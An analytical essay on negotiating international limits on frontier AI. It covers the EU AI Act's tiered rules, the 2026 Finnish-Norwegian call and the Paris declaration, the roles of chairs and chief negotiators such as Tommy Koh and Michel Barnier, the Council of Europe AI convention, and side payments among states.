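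### Approval in a one-party state

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's important treaties, but the Communist Party leadership has decided the matter by then. China's formal win-set is therefore whatever the leadership will accept. Chinese negotiators can't plausibly seek concessions by warning that the legislature might reject a deal, as American negotiators often do. But their counterparts have little reason to fear that China won't ratify a treaty it has signed.

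Resistance in China is more likely to appear after ratification, when officials and companies have to carry out the treaty. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Each country would set up a regulator independent of politicians, with the power to stop training runs and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the party and come under pressure from ministries, provinces and well-connected companies. The Chinese government could therefore sign such a treaty sincerely and still be unable to create the independent regulator it requires.

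Local officials add to the difficulty because their careers have depended heavily on economic growth. After China began a national campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved once the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province with a prominent AI company, such as Anhui with iFlytek, would have a similar reason to control what inspectors see. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a leader makes a promise in good faith and can't deliver it. A Chinese leader faces this risk mainly in the provinces, whereas an American president faces it mainly in the Senate.

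Terms modelled on the oversight of China's civil nuclear industry might work better. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work there with two Chinese bodies, both inside party-led ministries. The arrangement relies on technical competence and outside checks, and doesn't require the Chinese regulators to be politically independent. An AI agreement could likewise require central inspection and access for foreigners while letting each state organise its own regulator. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear plants are few and hard to hide, whereas a developer could train several models below a compute limit and then combine them.

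### How the EU agreed on rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of governments with different AI industries agreeing on binding rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model on which others build applications. By October, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, were moving towards heavier duties for only the most powerful models.

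France, Germany and Italy then objected even to that. In a joint paper of November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, standard descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should bind a company that uses a model to select job applicants, for instance, and leave the model's developer largely alone. Opponents replied that this would make small companies responsible for risks in models they had not built and could not inspect.

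The three governments signed the same paper for somewhat different reasons. France wanted to leave room for Mistral AI, a Paris company a few months old that announced €385 million of new investment that December. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and argued publicly against heavy rules. Days after the final deal, President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which announced a funding round of more than $500 million on 6 November from investors including Bosch and SAP. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said that Europe should regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the top level.

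Italy had no developer of similar standing, so company pressure explains its position less well. Its industry minister had hosted his French and German counterparts in Rome at the end of October, and all three stressed European competitiveness. Even for France and Germany, the timing and contacts don't prove that the companies changed their governments' minds. Both governments already wanted a national AI industry and might have resisted without lobbying.

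The voting rules gave France, Germany and Italy considerable power. Governments can block a law in the Council if at least four of them, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, vote against it. These three have about 47%, so they needed only one more country, however small. But the Parliament could also reject the law, and its representatives walked out of a meeting in November when the governments withdrew support for binding duties. Each side therefore had only a narrow range of deals it could approve, and could credibly say so. Neither wanted to lose the whole act, which covered much more than foundation models, and European elections were due in June 2024.

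Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The final law sorts general-purpose models into tiers.

| Type of model | Developer's duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| Openly released model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
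| Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | All the duties in the first row, plus safety evaluations, measures to reduce risk, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |

The threshold made agreement easier because Mistral and Aleph Alpha could expect to fall below it for the time being and face only the lighter duties. The Commission said at the time that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The three governments accepted binding duties and fines, which they had opposed in their paper, while the Parliament accepted that most models would escape the heavier duties. Codes of conduct kept a smaller role as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law. All the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, after France dropped its remaining reservations.

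Within weeks of the bargain, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies. Less than a year later, in July 2024, the company released a model that the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twice the threshold that had spared it.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed the accompanying code of practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's signature suggests that the duties were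 less harmful to a European developer than the French government had feared, or at least that the company could afford to comply by then.

### The September 2026 call

A looser group of states has no Council where a majority can outvote a reluctant member, so its joint statement can include only what every signatory will endorse. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. Neither country has a frontier developer to protect. Companies still had influence, but in the opposite direction from 2023. According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said that concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies had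 prompted the initiative.

Besides mandatory testing and independent evaluation, the call asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore an institution that would convene states, set standards and enable verification. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

The official text, which Finland's president published, also addresses the interests of states that mainly use AI. Its signatories want every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, and they promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That wording probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to join a call about risks from systems built elsewhere.

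Reports differ on how many countries signed at the launch. The official list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission and both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Straits Times counted the same 20 countries (Singapore and 19 others), plus the EU.

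A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had joined. The launch list names 21 national leaders and ministers, two of them from Finland, so she most likely counted Finland twice, though another country could have joined overnight. The late-November figure of 32 states includes later endorsements.

The launch list includes states with most types of AI industry. Canada and Germany have developers of general-purpose models, the Netherlands has ASML, and Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have taken part in the Gulf's investment in data centres. But the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India stayed out, according to Stanciuc. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker his own agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. South Korea is also missing from the list, so the Netherlands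 was the only leading supplier of chips or chip equipment to sign.

The signatories reached a common position partly by leaving hard questions open. They want testing to be mandatory, but they address the request to companies and don't say which government would compel companies to test. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. Støre's position was apparently stronger. In the Finnish announcement, he said development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it, a demand that is not in the joint text.

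Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him as proposing that the EU and the United States instead enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. National enforcement would be faster, and nothing in the call for a worldwide agreement prevents it. But it would reach developers in other countries only if they needed access to the EU or US market, and it depends on an American government that has so far opposed strict rules.

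### The Paris appeal and its company signatories

On 9 November Macron convened about fifty participants, many by video, to adopt the Paris Call declaration. Leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK attended, along with Bessent for the United States. According to the dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, only six governments signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the September call. The report also notes that the attendance list included no EU representatives, although the EU emphasizes its AI law, which binds three of the signatories.

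Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* names ten companies that also signed this declaration: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations signed too. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

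Only two of the ten companies, Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France, came from a country whose government signed at the launch. The others are American, German, Italian, Japanese or British. Other states therefore can't infer from a company's signature what its government will accept. However, an American official can no longer easily argue at home that OpenAI or Anthropic would find outside evaluation intolerable, because both have promised to permit it.

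The declaration assigns different duties to developers and governments. Developers commit to informing the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, helping qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and building mechanisms to shut them down. ABC Color adds that governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. The signatories will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

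These promises are more concrete than the September call on shutdown, whistleblowers and liability. They are weaker on testing, because developers agreed to help outside experts but not to wait for their approval before releasing a model. The reported commitments also do not include an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds. The companies' part in the declaration may explain the difference, since each could refuse to sign a text it disliked. But a government could equally have kept out a testing requirement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

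Libnanews also reports that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the appeal has no means of enforcement. This criticism fairly describes the declaration. Whether its promises have any effect will depend on whether the signatories later write them into national law or a treaty.

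France's wider policy is a reason for doubt. On 2 December Macron told a summit at the Élysée that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that they could win the AI race. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) describes plans by eight large companies, including a joint project by Mistral and ASML to build European computing capacity for frontier models. The Dutch prime minister had launched the initiative with Macron, and Stubb attended, so leaders who had called for control of frontier AI were now also supporting a European effort to build it.

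The two policies are compatible as long as control means evaluation and incident reports, but they would conflict if it meant a compute limit. A cap near the frontier does France little harm only while Mistral is well behind. If the new project succeeds, the same cap would restrain Mistral and reduce ASML's sales, which would probably narrow the range of agreements that could win domestic approval in France and the Netherlands.

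### What it costs to bridge the differences

Vague wording is the easiest way to get states with different interests to endorse the same text. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France and India, could all endorse AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" because none of these words obliged them to change anything. The United States and the UK still declined. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. A government that objects to the direction of a text may still refuse to sign it, however vague the wording. Vague wording also postpones disputes until somebody has to apply it, and because no state can show that another has broken such a promise, the text is nearly useless as a concession in later talks.

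Tiered duties let members keep a definite rule while applying its expensive requirements only to some developers. This made the AI Act possible, but it also leads to continual argument about where the threshold belongs. A threshold that had protected Mistral became a burden within months as the company grew, and better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated. In wider talks, if middle powers set the threshold, the heaviest duties fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, whose governments had no part in setting it and may regard it as an attack on their industries.

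Exemptions remove an activity from the rule. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which spared member states a fight over powers they guard closely. A similar exemption in a frontier AI agreement would be far more damaging, because a government could move a large training run into its defence ministry and continue it there, and inspectors would have no right to ask about it. The AI Act's partial exemption for openly released models is less dangerous. It stops at the systemic-risk tier, so a developer can't escape the most important rules by publishing its model.

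A group can also do the reverse and apply a strict rule to a narrow subject. Macron said in November that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before releasing models to children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that the plan belonged to a separate charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic were to join. The developers were apparently willing to accept checks before release where the subject was popular and the affected market limited. A coalition could start there, although the tests needed to protect children from harmful products differ from those that would detect a model capable of attacking a power grid.

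Delaying the date when rules apply gives reluctant members time. The EU brought the AI Act into force in August 2024, applied the general-purpose duties a year later and allowed fines a year after that. Companies can use the time to prepare or to campaign for further delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the act. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, arguing that technical standards were late, and the EU postponed those rules before they took effect. Delay is also a problem for frontier AI because developers release new models several times a year, so a rule that starts in two years will govern systems that its drafters never examined.

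Tiered obligations and delayed start dates still leave a duty that other states can eventually check, while vague wording and broad exemptions mostly just keep more states signed on. A coalition that wants something from Washington or Beijing needs terms definite enough for the two governments to accept, refuse or trade concessions for. It should therefore generally prefer tiers and delays, even if fewer states join.

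### Whether the least demanding member sets the terms

Critics of common positions often argue that a group can go no further than its least willing member. The best-known version of this idea is the "law of the least ambitious program", which the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described in 1980. On the invented scale of testing rules used earlier, three states might accept at most 30, 50 and 80. If each has a veto and the same rule applies to all, the strictest possible common position is 30.

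The members may be able to agree on a stricter rule for frontier models if the rule can vary with model size. Suppose the state whose limit is 30 opposes a stricter rule only because its own mid-sized developer would have to pay for the tests. It may accept a rule of 70 for models larger than that developer builds and 20 for all others. The group's position would then be much stricter than 30 on frontier models, but weaker on smaller ones. Tiers won't help if the state objects on principle or because it hopes to host a frontier developer soon.

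The AI Act is mostly evidence against the pessimistic view. France, Germany and Italy wanted the weakest rules for foundation models, but the final law included binding duties and fines. However, they were bargaining within unusually strong institutions. They needed a fourth government to block the law, the Parliament had its own veto, and all sides wanted the rest of the law to pass. Countries negotiating a joint approach to an AI treaty would normally face none of these pressures.

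The September call fits the pessimistic view better. Its text contains no demand about the pace of development, although one of its two founders evidently wanted one, and it commits nobody to a threshold or a date. It does include mandatory testing and an international institution, which the American government would almost certainly have struck out. The signatories could include these because a group of volunteers can choose its members and go ahead without states that would weaken its text. However, the September group went ahead without both of the states whose developers are at the frontier.

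## What a chief negotiator does

A coalition with a common position still has to win over the states outside it. Its chief negotiator leads its side of the talks and tries to get it the best terms. The chair presides over the whole negotiation, may draft the text, and should help all the parties agree.

The lawyer and diplomat Tommy Koh was Singapore's chief negotiator for its free trade agreement with the United States and for the opening of diplomatic relations with China, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Bio data of Professor Tommy Koh* (2026). In 1981 and 1982 he was also president of the UN conference that wrote the modern law of the sea. Everyone expected him to favour Singapore in the trade talks, but he would have been of little use as conference president if other delegations had thought he was doing so there.

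### From the mandate to the vote at home

The Brexit talks illustrate a chief negotiator's work. Michel Barnier, a former French minister, spoke for 27 EU states with very different stakes. Ireland had a land border with the UK, for example, while some eastern members traded little with it.

He first needed a mandate, the instructions that limit what a negotiator may accept. The 27 leaders adopted guidelines in April 2017, and their ministers added detailed directives in May. The governments also had to choose who would negotiate. According to the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, some wanted the Council to lead because they sit in it themselves. They settled on the European Commission because it represents the EU's general interest. The states behind the September call for control of frontier AI have no such body. They would have to appoint an official from one member state,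 and the other members would wonder whether that official was protecting their own country's industry.

The negotiator then has to learn what each member could really accept. Members exaggerate to their own negotiator as well as to the other side, calling every demand essential in the hope that the negotiator will defend more of them. Barnier's team held more than 150 meetings with national delegations and briefed them before and after each round, according to the European Policy Centre's *The next phase of Brexit negotiations*. Such regular contact helps a negotiator tell which demands would decide a government's vote and which it would trade away.

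The next task is drafting. The Commission published a complete draft of the withdrawal treaty in February 2018, before Britain had produced one. British officials then had to argue for changes to the EU's wording, and each change the EU accepted looked like a concession.

To trade concessions, a negotiator looks for terms that matter little to one side and a lot to the other. The order in which issues are discussed affects what each side has left to offer. In the Brexit talks, the EU refused to discuss future trade until there was "sufficient progress" on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border, and its national leaders decided when there was enough (European Policy Centre, 2019). Britain therefore had to make concessions on the EU's priorities before it could discuss its own.

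The other side will try to make separate deals with individual members of the coalition. The European Council's 2017 guidelines ruled out separate talks between member states and Britain on its withdrawal. A coalition on AI would be easier to split. The United States could offer a Gulf state export licences for chips in return for softening its position on testing, and the Gulf state might gain more from the licences than from anything the coalition could win for it. A ban on side talks would then be hard to enforce, so the negotiator would need to offer the state something comparable inside the joint deal.

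The last task is to win approval for the agreement at home, and it begins long before the signing. Barnier met regularly with a group from the European Parliament, whose consent the EU needed. Theresa May, the British prime minister, reached an agreement with the EU in November 2018, but her own party had never accepted the compromises in it. The House of Commons rejected it by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019 and twice more by the end of March.

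### How tight the mandate should be

A group that sends a negotiator faces what economists call an agency problem, because the negotiator may know things the group does not and may want something different. A tight mandate protects the members but leaves the negotiator little to trade. With a looser one, the negotiator can trade freely but may return with a deal that some members reject.

Suppose states P and Q send one negotiator to talks with the leading AI states. P mainly wants strict testing of models, and Q mainly wants access to compute. A package of terms scores from 0 to 100 on each issue. P gives testing a weight of 0.8 and access a weight of 0.2, and Q does the reverse. Each state will approve a package that scores at least 50 under its own weights.

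| Package on offer (invented) | Testing | Access | Worth to P | Worth to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 45 | 75 | 51 | 69 |
| More access | 30 | 95 | 43 | 82 |

If the mandate requires at least 50 on each subject, the negotiator has to refuse both packages, although P and Q would each have approved the one with more testing. If it requires only the highest total value, the negotiator will choose the package with more access, which totals 125 compared with 120 for the other, and P will reject it.

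P could avoid both mistakes by telling the negotiator its exchange rate, which is four points of access for each point of testing. The negotiator would then know that a testing score of 45 requires an access score of at least 70. But if that instruction leaked, the leading states would offer 70 instead of 75.

Members also find it hard to judge the negotiator's work, because a poor result may come from a stubborn opponent or a weak negotiator, and only the people in the room can tell which. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, notes that governments nevertheless tend to avoid strong controls on whoever represents them, because such controls reduce the chance of a deal.

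In the Brexit talks, the EU combined a firm mandate with constant reporting. *Die „Methode Barnier“* (von Ondarza) lists a strong mandate from the national leaders, a single negotiator, close coordination with the member states and the Parliament, and a high level of transparency. The EU even published its mandates. This openness suited a party that was stronger than its opponent and planned to concede little. An AI coalition that needed to make large concessions to Washington would lose more by showing its instructions. It might do better to keep its negotiator's limits confidential and require the negotiator to consult the members before going below them.

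### The single negotiating text

In large negotiations, every delegation can propose wording, so a draft soon has several rival versions of each clause. A single negotiating text replaces them with one. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, stresses that nobody has negotiated this text when it first appears and that it commits no one. Its purpose is to draw states away from their opening positions.

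1. The parties present their own proposals and get stuck.
2. They ask the chair to write one version of every clause.
3. The chair asks each delegation, often in private, which parts it could not sign and why.
4. The chair revises the text where a change would gain more support than it loses, and repeats the consultations.
5. When further changes no longer bring anyone closer, the parties accept or reject the whole text.

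The law of the sea conference turned to this method in 1975. After six weeks of deadlock, delegates asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a text, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. In June 1977 they asked the president and the three chairs to merge the separate parts into one document, as the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* records. One revision followed in 1979 and two more in 1980.

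Alan Beesley, Canada's ambassador and chair of the drafting committee, writes in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that delegates wanted a single treaty to prevent states from choosing among conventions. Canada had done this after an earlier conference in 1958, ratifying the one convention it liked and ignoring the rest. The delegates therefore treated every settlement as provisional until the whole package was ready, and eventually agreed to allow no reservations.

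The person who writes the text has considerable influence. Suppose rival drafts of an AI treaty set the compute threshold at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chair puts 10²⁵ in the text. No state has accepted that number, but a delegation that wants a different one must now persuade the rest to change the text, and may have to give up something in return.

Jens Evensen of Norway led informal talks on seabed mining at the law of the sea conference and produced a compromise. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible, altered it in ways that favoured the developing countries, and the American delegation protested strongly. The conference kept using a single negotiating text, but in 1978 it decided that no president or chair could revise it on their own initiative unless the change had widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

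### Why states give a chair power

Tallberg gives three reasons why governments that guard their independence hand so much control to a chair. Without somebody to order the agenda, a large conference can keep moving between proposals without settling on one, because for every proposal some group of states prefers another. A group may also need one person to speak for it to outsiders. And parties who hide what they would accept can miss a deal that all of them want.

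The earlier example of States F and G shows how a chair can prevent this last failure. F could accept a testing rule of up to 60, and G needed at least 40. If F claims its limit is 45 and G claims to need 50, no rule appears acceptable to both. A chair who has heard both true limits in confidence knows that both states would accept anything from 40 to 60.

That knowledge also lets the chair choose who gains. A chair who favours light rules can propose 42, and one who favours strict rules can propose 58. F and G would approve either, and might never learn that another deal was possible. Tallberg argues that chairs will exploit this, since they know more than the parties and control who speaks, when meetings take place and which text the parties discuss.

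Voting rules limit what a chair can do. Where every state must agree, few deals are possible, so the chair has little room to choose among them. Majority voting leaves more room. States can also elect a chair from a country with moderate or weak preferences on the subject, appoint two chairs to watch each other, or rotate the office.

Tallberg tested the theory on EU negotiations that Germany and France chaired. France held the presidency in 2000, when governments renegotiated their voting weights in the Council, and it kept as many votes as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two countries already had equal votes and any change needed unanimity, so France could have blocked a change without the presidency.

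Chairs may also hold back because they believe they should be fair. Tallberg describes this alternative, in which a chair's influence comes from a reputation for impartiality that favouritism would destroy. Similarly, *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) found that parties to climate talks let a chair go beyond procedure and propose compromises when they think the chair is competent and acting in everyone's interest. A chair who expects to need the parties' trust for years also has a selfish reason to be fair, so the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

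### What Tommy Koh changed

Before he became president of the law of the sea conference, Koh led its group on the financial terms of seabed mining, which were the payments that companies would make to a new international authority. The conference had 164 participating states and opposed creating small negotiating groups, so he worked through informal ones. In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh describes three stages: an open meeting of about 140 delegations, a group of about 30 experts, and a final group of four. In the final group, Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan represented the developing countries and negotiated with the United States.

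Delegates also had a computer model of a seabed mine, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that calculated how each proposed fee would affect a company's profits. In the model, large fees charged before production began reduced profits much more than payments that rose with profits. Since both sides could use the model, they could argue about how to divide the money without first settling whose forecast to believe.

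As president, Koh used procedure to avoid votes. In April 1982, delegations submitted 30 amendments to the draft convention. The United Nations' *168th meeting* (1982) records that he postponed voting on them for eight days while he looked for agreement. Most sponsors withdrew their amendments, and none that went to a vote passed. The package survived, but he could not obtain consensus on the convention as a whole. The United States demanded a recorded vote and opposed the convention, which was adopted by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions.

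Even good chairing could not overcome the American refusal. President Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, objected to the seabed mining rules that its predecessors had helped to negotiate, and Koh had nothing to offer that would win its acceptance. Most industrial countries joined only after a further agreement in 1994 changed those rules, and the United States has still not joined.

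The best evidence for Koh's personal effect comes from 1992. Talks on the Rio Declaration, a set of principles on environment and development, stalled when the developing countries lost confidence in the chairman's impartiality. All the parties agreed that Koh should take over, and they finished the text two days later, according to Harvard Law School. The chair changed while the parties and the subject stayed the same, which is rare in diplomacy. But Koh also insisted on negotiating in much smaller groups, and the session was about to end, so his skill may not explain all the difference.

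### Copenhagen and Cancún

The climate conferences of 2009 and 2010 offer a comparison on a larger scale. Denmark chaired the first, in Copenhagen. A Danish draft leaked to the press on the second day, and many developing countries concluded that the hosts had secretly been writing a deal with rich states. For the final days, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen took over the chair from Connie Hedegaard, an experienced climate minister. Fewer than thirty leaders then wrote the Copenhagen Accord in a side room. When it reached the full conference, several states that had not been in the room objected, and the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

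Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister, chaired the next conference in Cancún. She promised that there was no secret text and kept her consultations open to any delegation. She asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work on the hardest subjects. When she presented her text on the last day, delegates applauded. Only Bolivia opposed it, and she ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto.

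However, the Cancún Agreements kept much of the Copenhagen Accord's substance, including its 2°C limit on warming, its national pledges, and its promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries. The major powers had already made these concessions in Copenhagen, expectations were much lower in 2010, and governments feared that a second failure would end the UN talks. Espinosa probably made the difference between a text that almost everyone adopted and one that the conference merely noted. She is much less likely to have changed what the United States or China would do about emissions.

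### Whether leaders or interests decided the results

Some scholars think leadership explains very little. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik examined five major bargains in European integration and argued in 1999 that international officials had rarely made much difference. In his view, national governments had enough information and ideas of their own, and struck deals when their interests were compatible.

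The Brexit talks can support either view. Schuette's *Forging Unity* credits Barnier's team with keeping the 27 member states united by shaping the agenda, brokering deals among them and reaching an agreement that all of them signed. But UCL (2018) describes the EU as already having strong bargaining power before it used the order and structure of the talks to gain more. Britain depended on their trade far more than the EU did, and the exit procedure set a two-year deadline that only a unanimous EU could extend. Every member also wanted to protect the single market. The same governments quarrelled bitterly over migration in those years, so their unity over Brexit was not a matter of habit. They probably would have stayed united under a less skilled negotiator, though with more suspicion and perhaps an open dispute over Ireland.

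These cases suggest that a good chair or chief negotiator in frontier AI talks can find a deal inside the bargaining range and keep the parties from missing it. They give little reason to think a negotiator could persuade a leader to accept a deal if it prefers racing to any on offer.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest case for AI is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's 46 member states negotiated the text over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official with long experience of internet diplomacy, led the negotiating committee from its start in 2022. He prepared a first draft with the secretariat, and the committee negotiated from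 this single text.

The Commission wanted to negotiate for the EU's members because the convention overlapped with the AI Act. It had no mandate when the talks began, and they slowed while it obtained one. In November 2022 the Council of the EU authorised it to negotiate and told it to keep the convention compatible with EU law. But the EU did not agree on the AI Act until December 2023, so for most of the talks the Commission had to insist on consistency with a law whose content was still undecided. This left it little freedom to make commitments.

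The main dispute was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind public authorities and let each state decide about business, and the UK, Canada, Japan and Israel were sympathetic. The Commission resisted a general exemption for companies, and campaigners warned that a treaty without the private sector would not cover most of the AI industry. The United States was not a member of the organisation, but an AI convention without the leading state would have been worth much less, which gave its delegation leverage.

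Negotiators settled the matter in March 2024 by giving each party some choice in how to cover private companies. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address" the risks and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures".

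Three declarations listed in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, show the range of approaches to private actors. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The formula required little change within the EU, since the AI Act already bound companies there, and it let the United States sign without promising new duties for its developers. Schneider's committee found wording that fitted both positions, but neither side moved far, so interests seem to explain the result well.

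The EU presented the outcome to its own public as a victory. Ursula von der Leyen wrote "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global" when the convention opened for signature in September 2024, as Eunews reported. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026.

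By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, the UK or Ukraine.

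Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests why governments are waiting to ratify. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new national rules. Once the convention is in force, its parties would also meet regularly to interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out. A government that has only signed already gets credit for supporting the treaty, and has the much lighter duty of avoiding acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

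### Technical staff and access to developers

A negotiator on frontier AI would need to know how each proposed clause would affect developers. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who head the US–China channel, are economic officials, and few diplomats could say whether a compute threshold would apply to a particular model. The negotiator's staff should include people who have trained large models, people who test them, and specialists in chips and data centres. They could look for loopholes in a draft before the other side does, for instance by asking whether a developer could split one training run among several companies.

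Smaller states would need help to take part. Koh recalled that at the law of the sea conference, non-governmental organisations brought independent experts to meet delegates and helped developing countries close the knowledge gap. AI talks could use a shared model like the MIT one to estimate how a given limit would affect each state's developers, chip makers and users. The parties can trust such a model even when its forecasts are poor, and AI forecasts would need revision far sooner than those for seabed mining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 March 2023* (2023) reported that delegates were discussing an updated MIT model, more than forty years after the first, because they still had not settled the financial terms of seabed mining.

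Developers hold much of the information a negotiator needs, such as what their unreleased systems can do, how much compute they used, and what a test or a delay would cost. Because the agreement would restrict them, they have reason to overstate that cost. Some formal contacts already exist, such as the cooperation agreement on human rights and AI that the Council of Europe signed with Microsoft in 2026. For a treaty that sets limits, a negotiator would need more than meetings with company representatives. Staff with security clearance should be able to examine test results and compute records directly, compare several companies' figures, and consult the UK's AI Security Institute or a similar body. Developers will refuse if they expect their secrets to reach competitors, so the negotiator would have to agree beforehand on who may see the data and what the other delegations will learn from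 it.

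## Paying states to accept limits

Sometimes even a skilled negotiator cannot find a deal that every necessary party prefers to no agreement unless the states that gain compensate the ones that lose. They can do this with side payments, which are money, technology or access given to a state so that it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse.

### How large a payment must be

In the invented three-state example, State A, the leader, refuses a limit on new AI systems because it would lose 2. Suppose State B, the follower, now offers 1 to State A, and State C, the equipment supplier, offers it 2.

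| State (invented) | Limit alone | Payment | Limit with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | Receives 3 | +1 |
| B | +3 | Pays 1 | +2 |
| C | +4 | Pays 2 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The total is still 5, because a payment only moves value from one state to another. The payment works here because B and C together gain 7, which is more than the 2 that A loses. If A lost 8 from the limit, it would refuse even if B and C gave it everything they gained.

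A accepts any total payment above 2. B and C benefit from any total below 7, as long as B pays less than 3 and C less than 4. Within that wide range, A will overstate the value of its lead to get a larger payment. Dividing the joint gain equally would leave each state with about 1.67, with B paying about 1.33 and C about 2.33, but the states don't have to choose that division. Aarne and Petrie likewise suggest that a follower could use concessions to bring in a leader that doesn't want an equal agreement.

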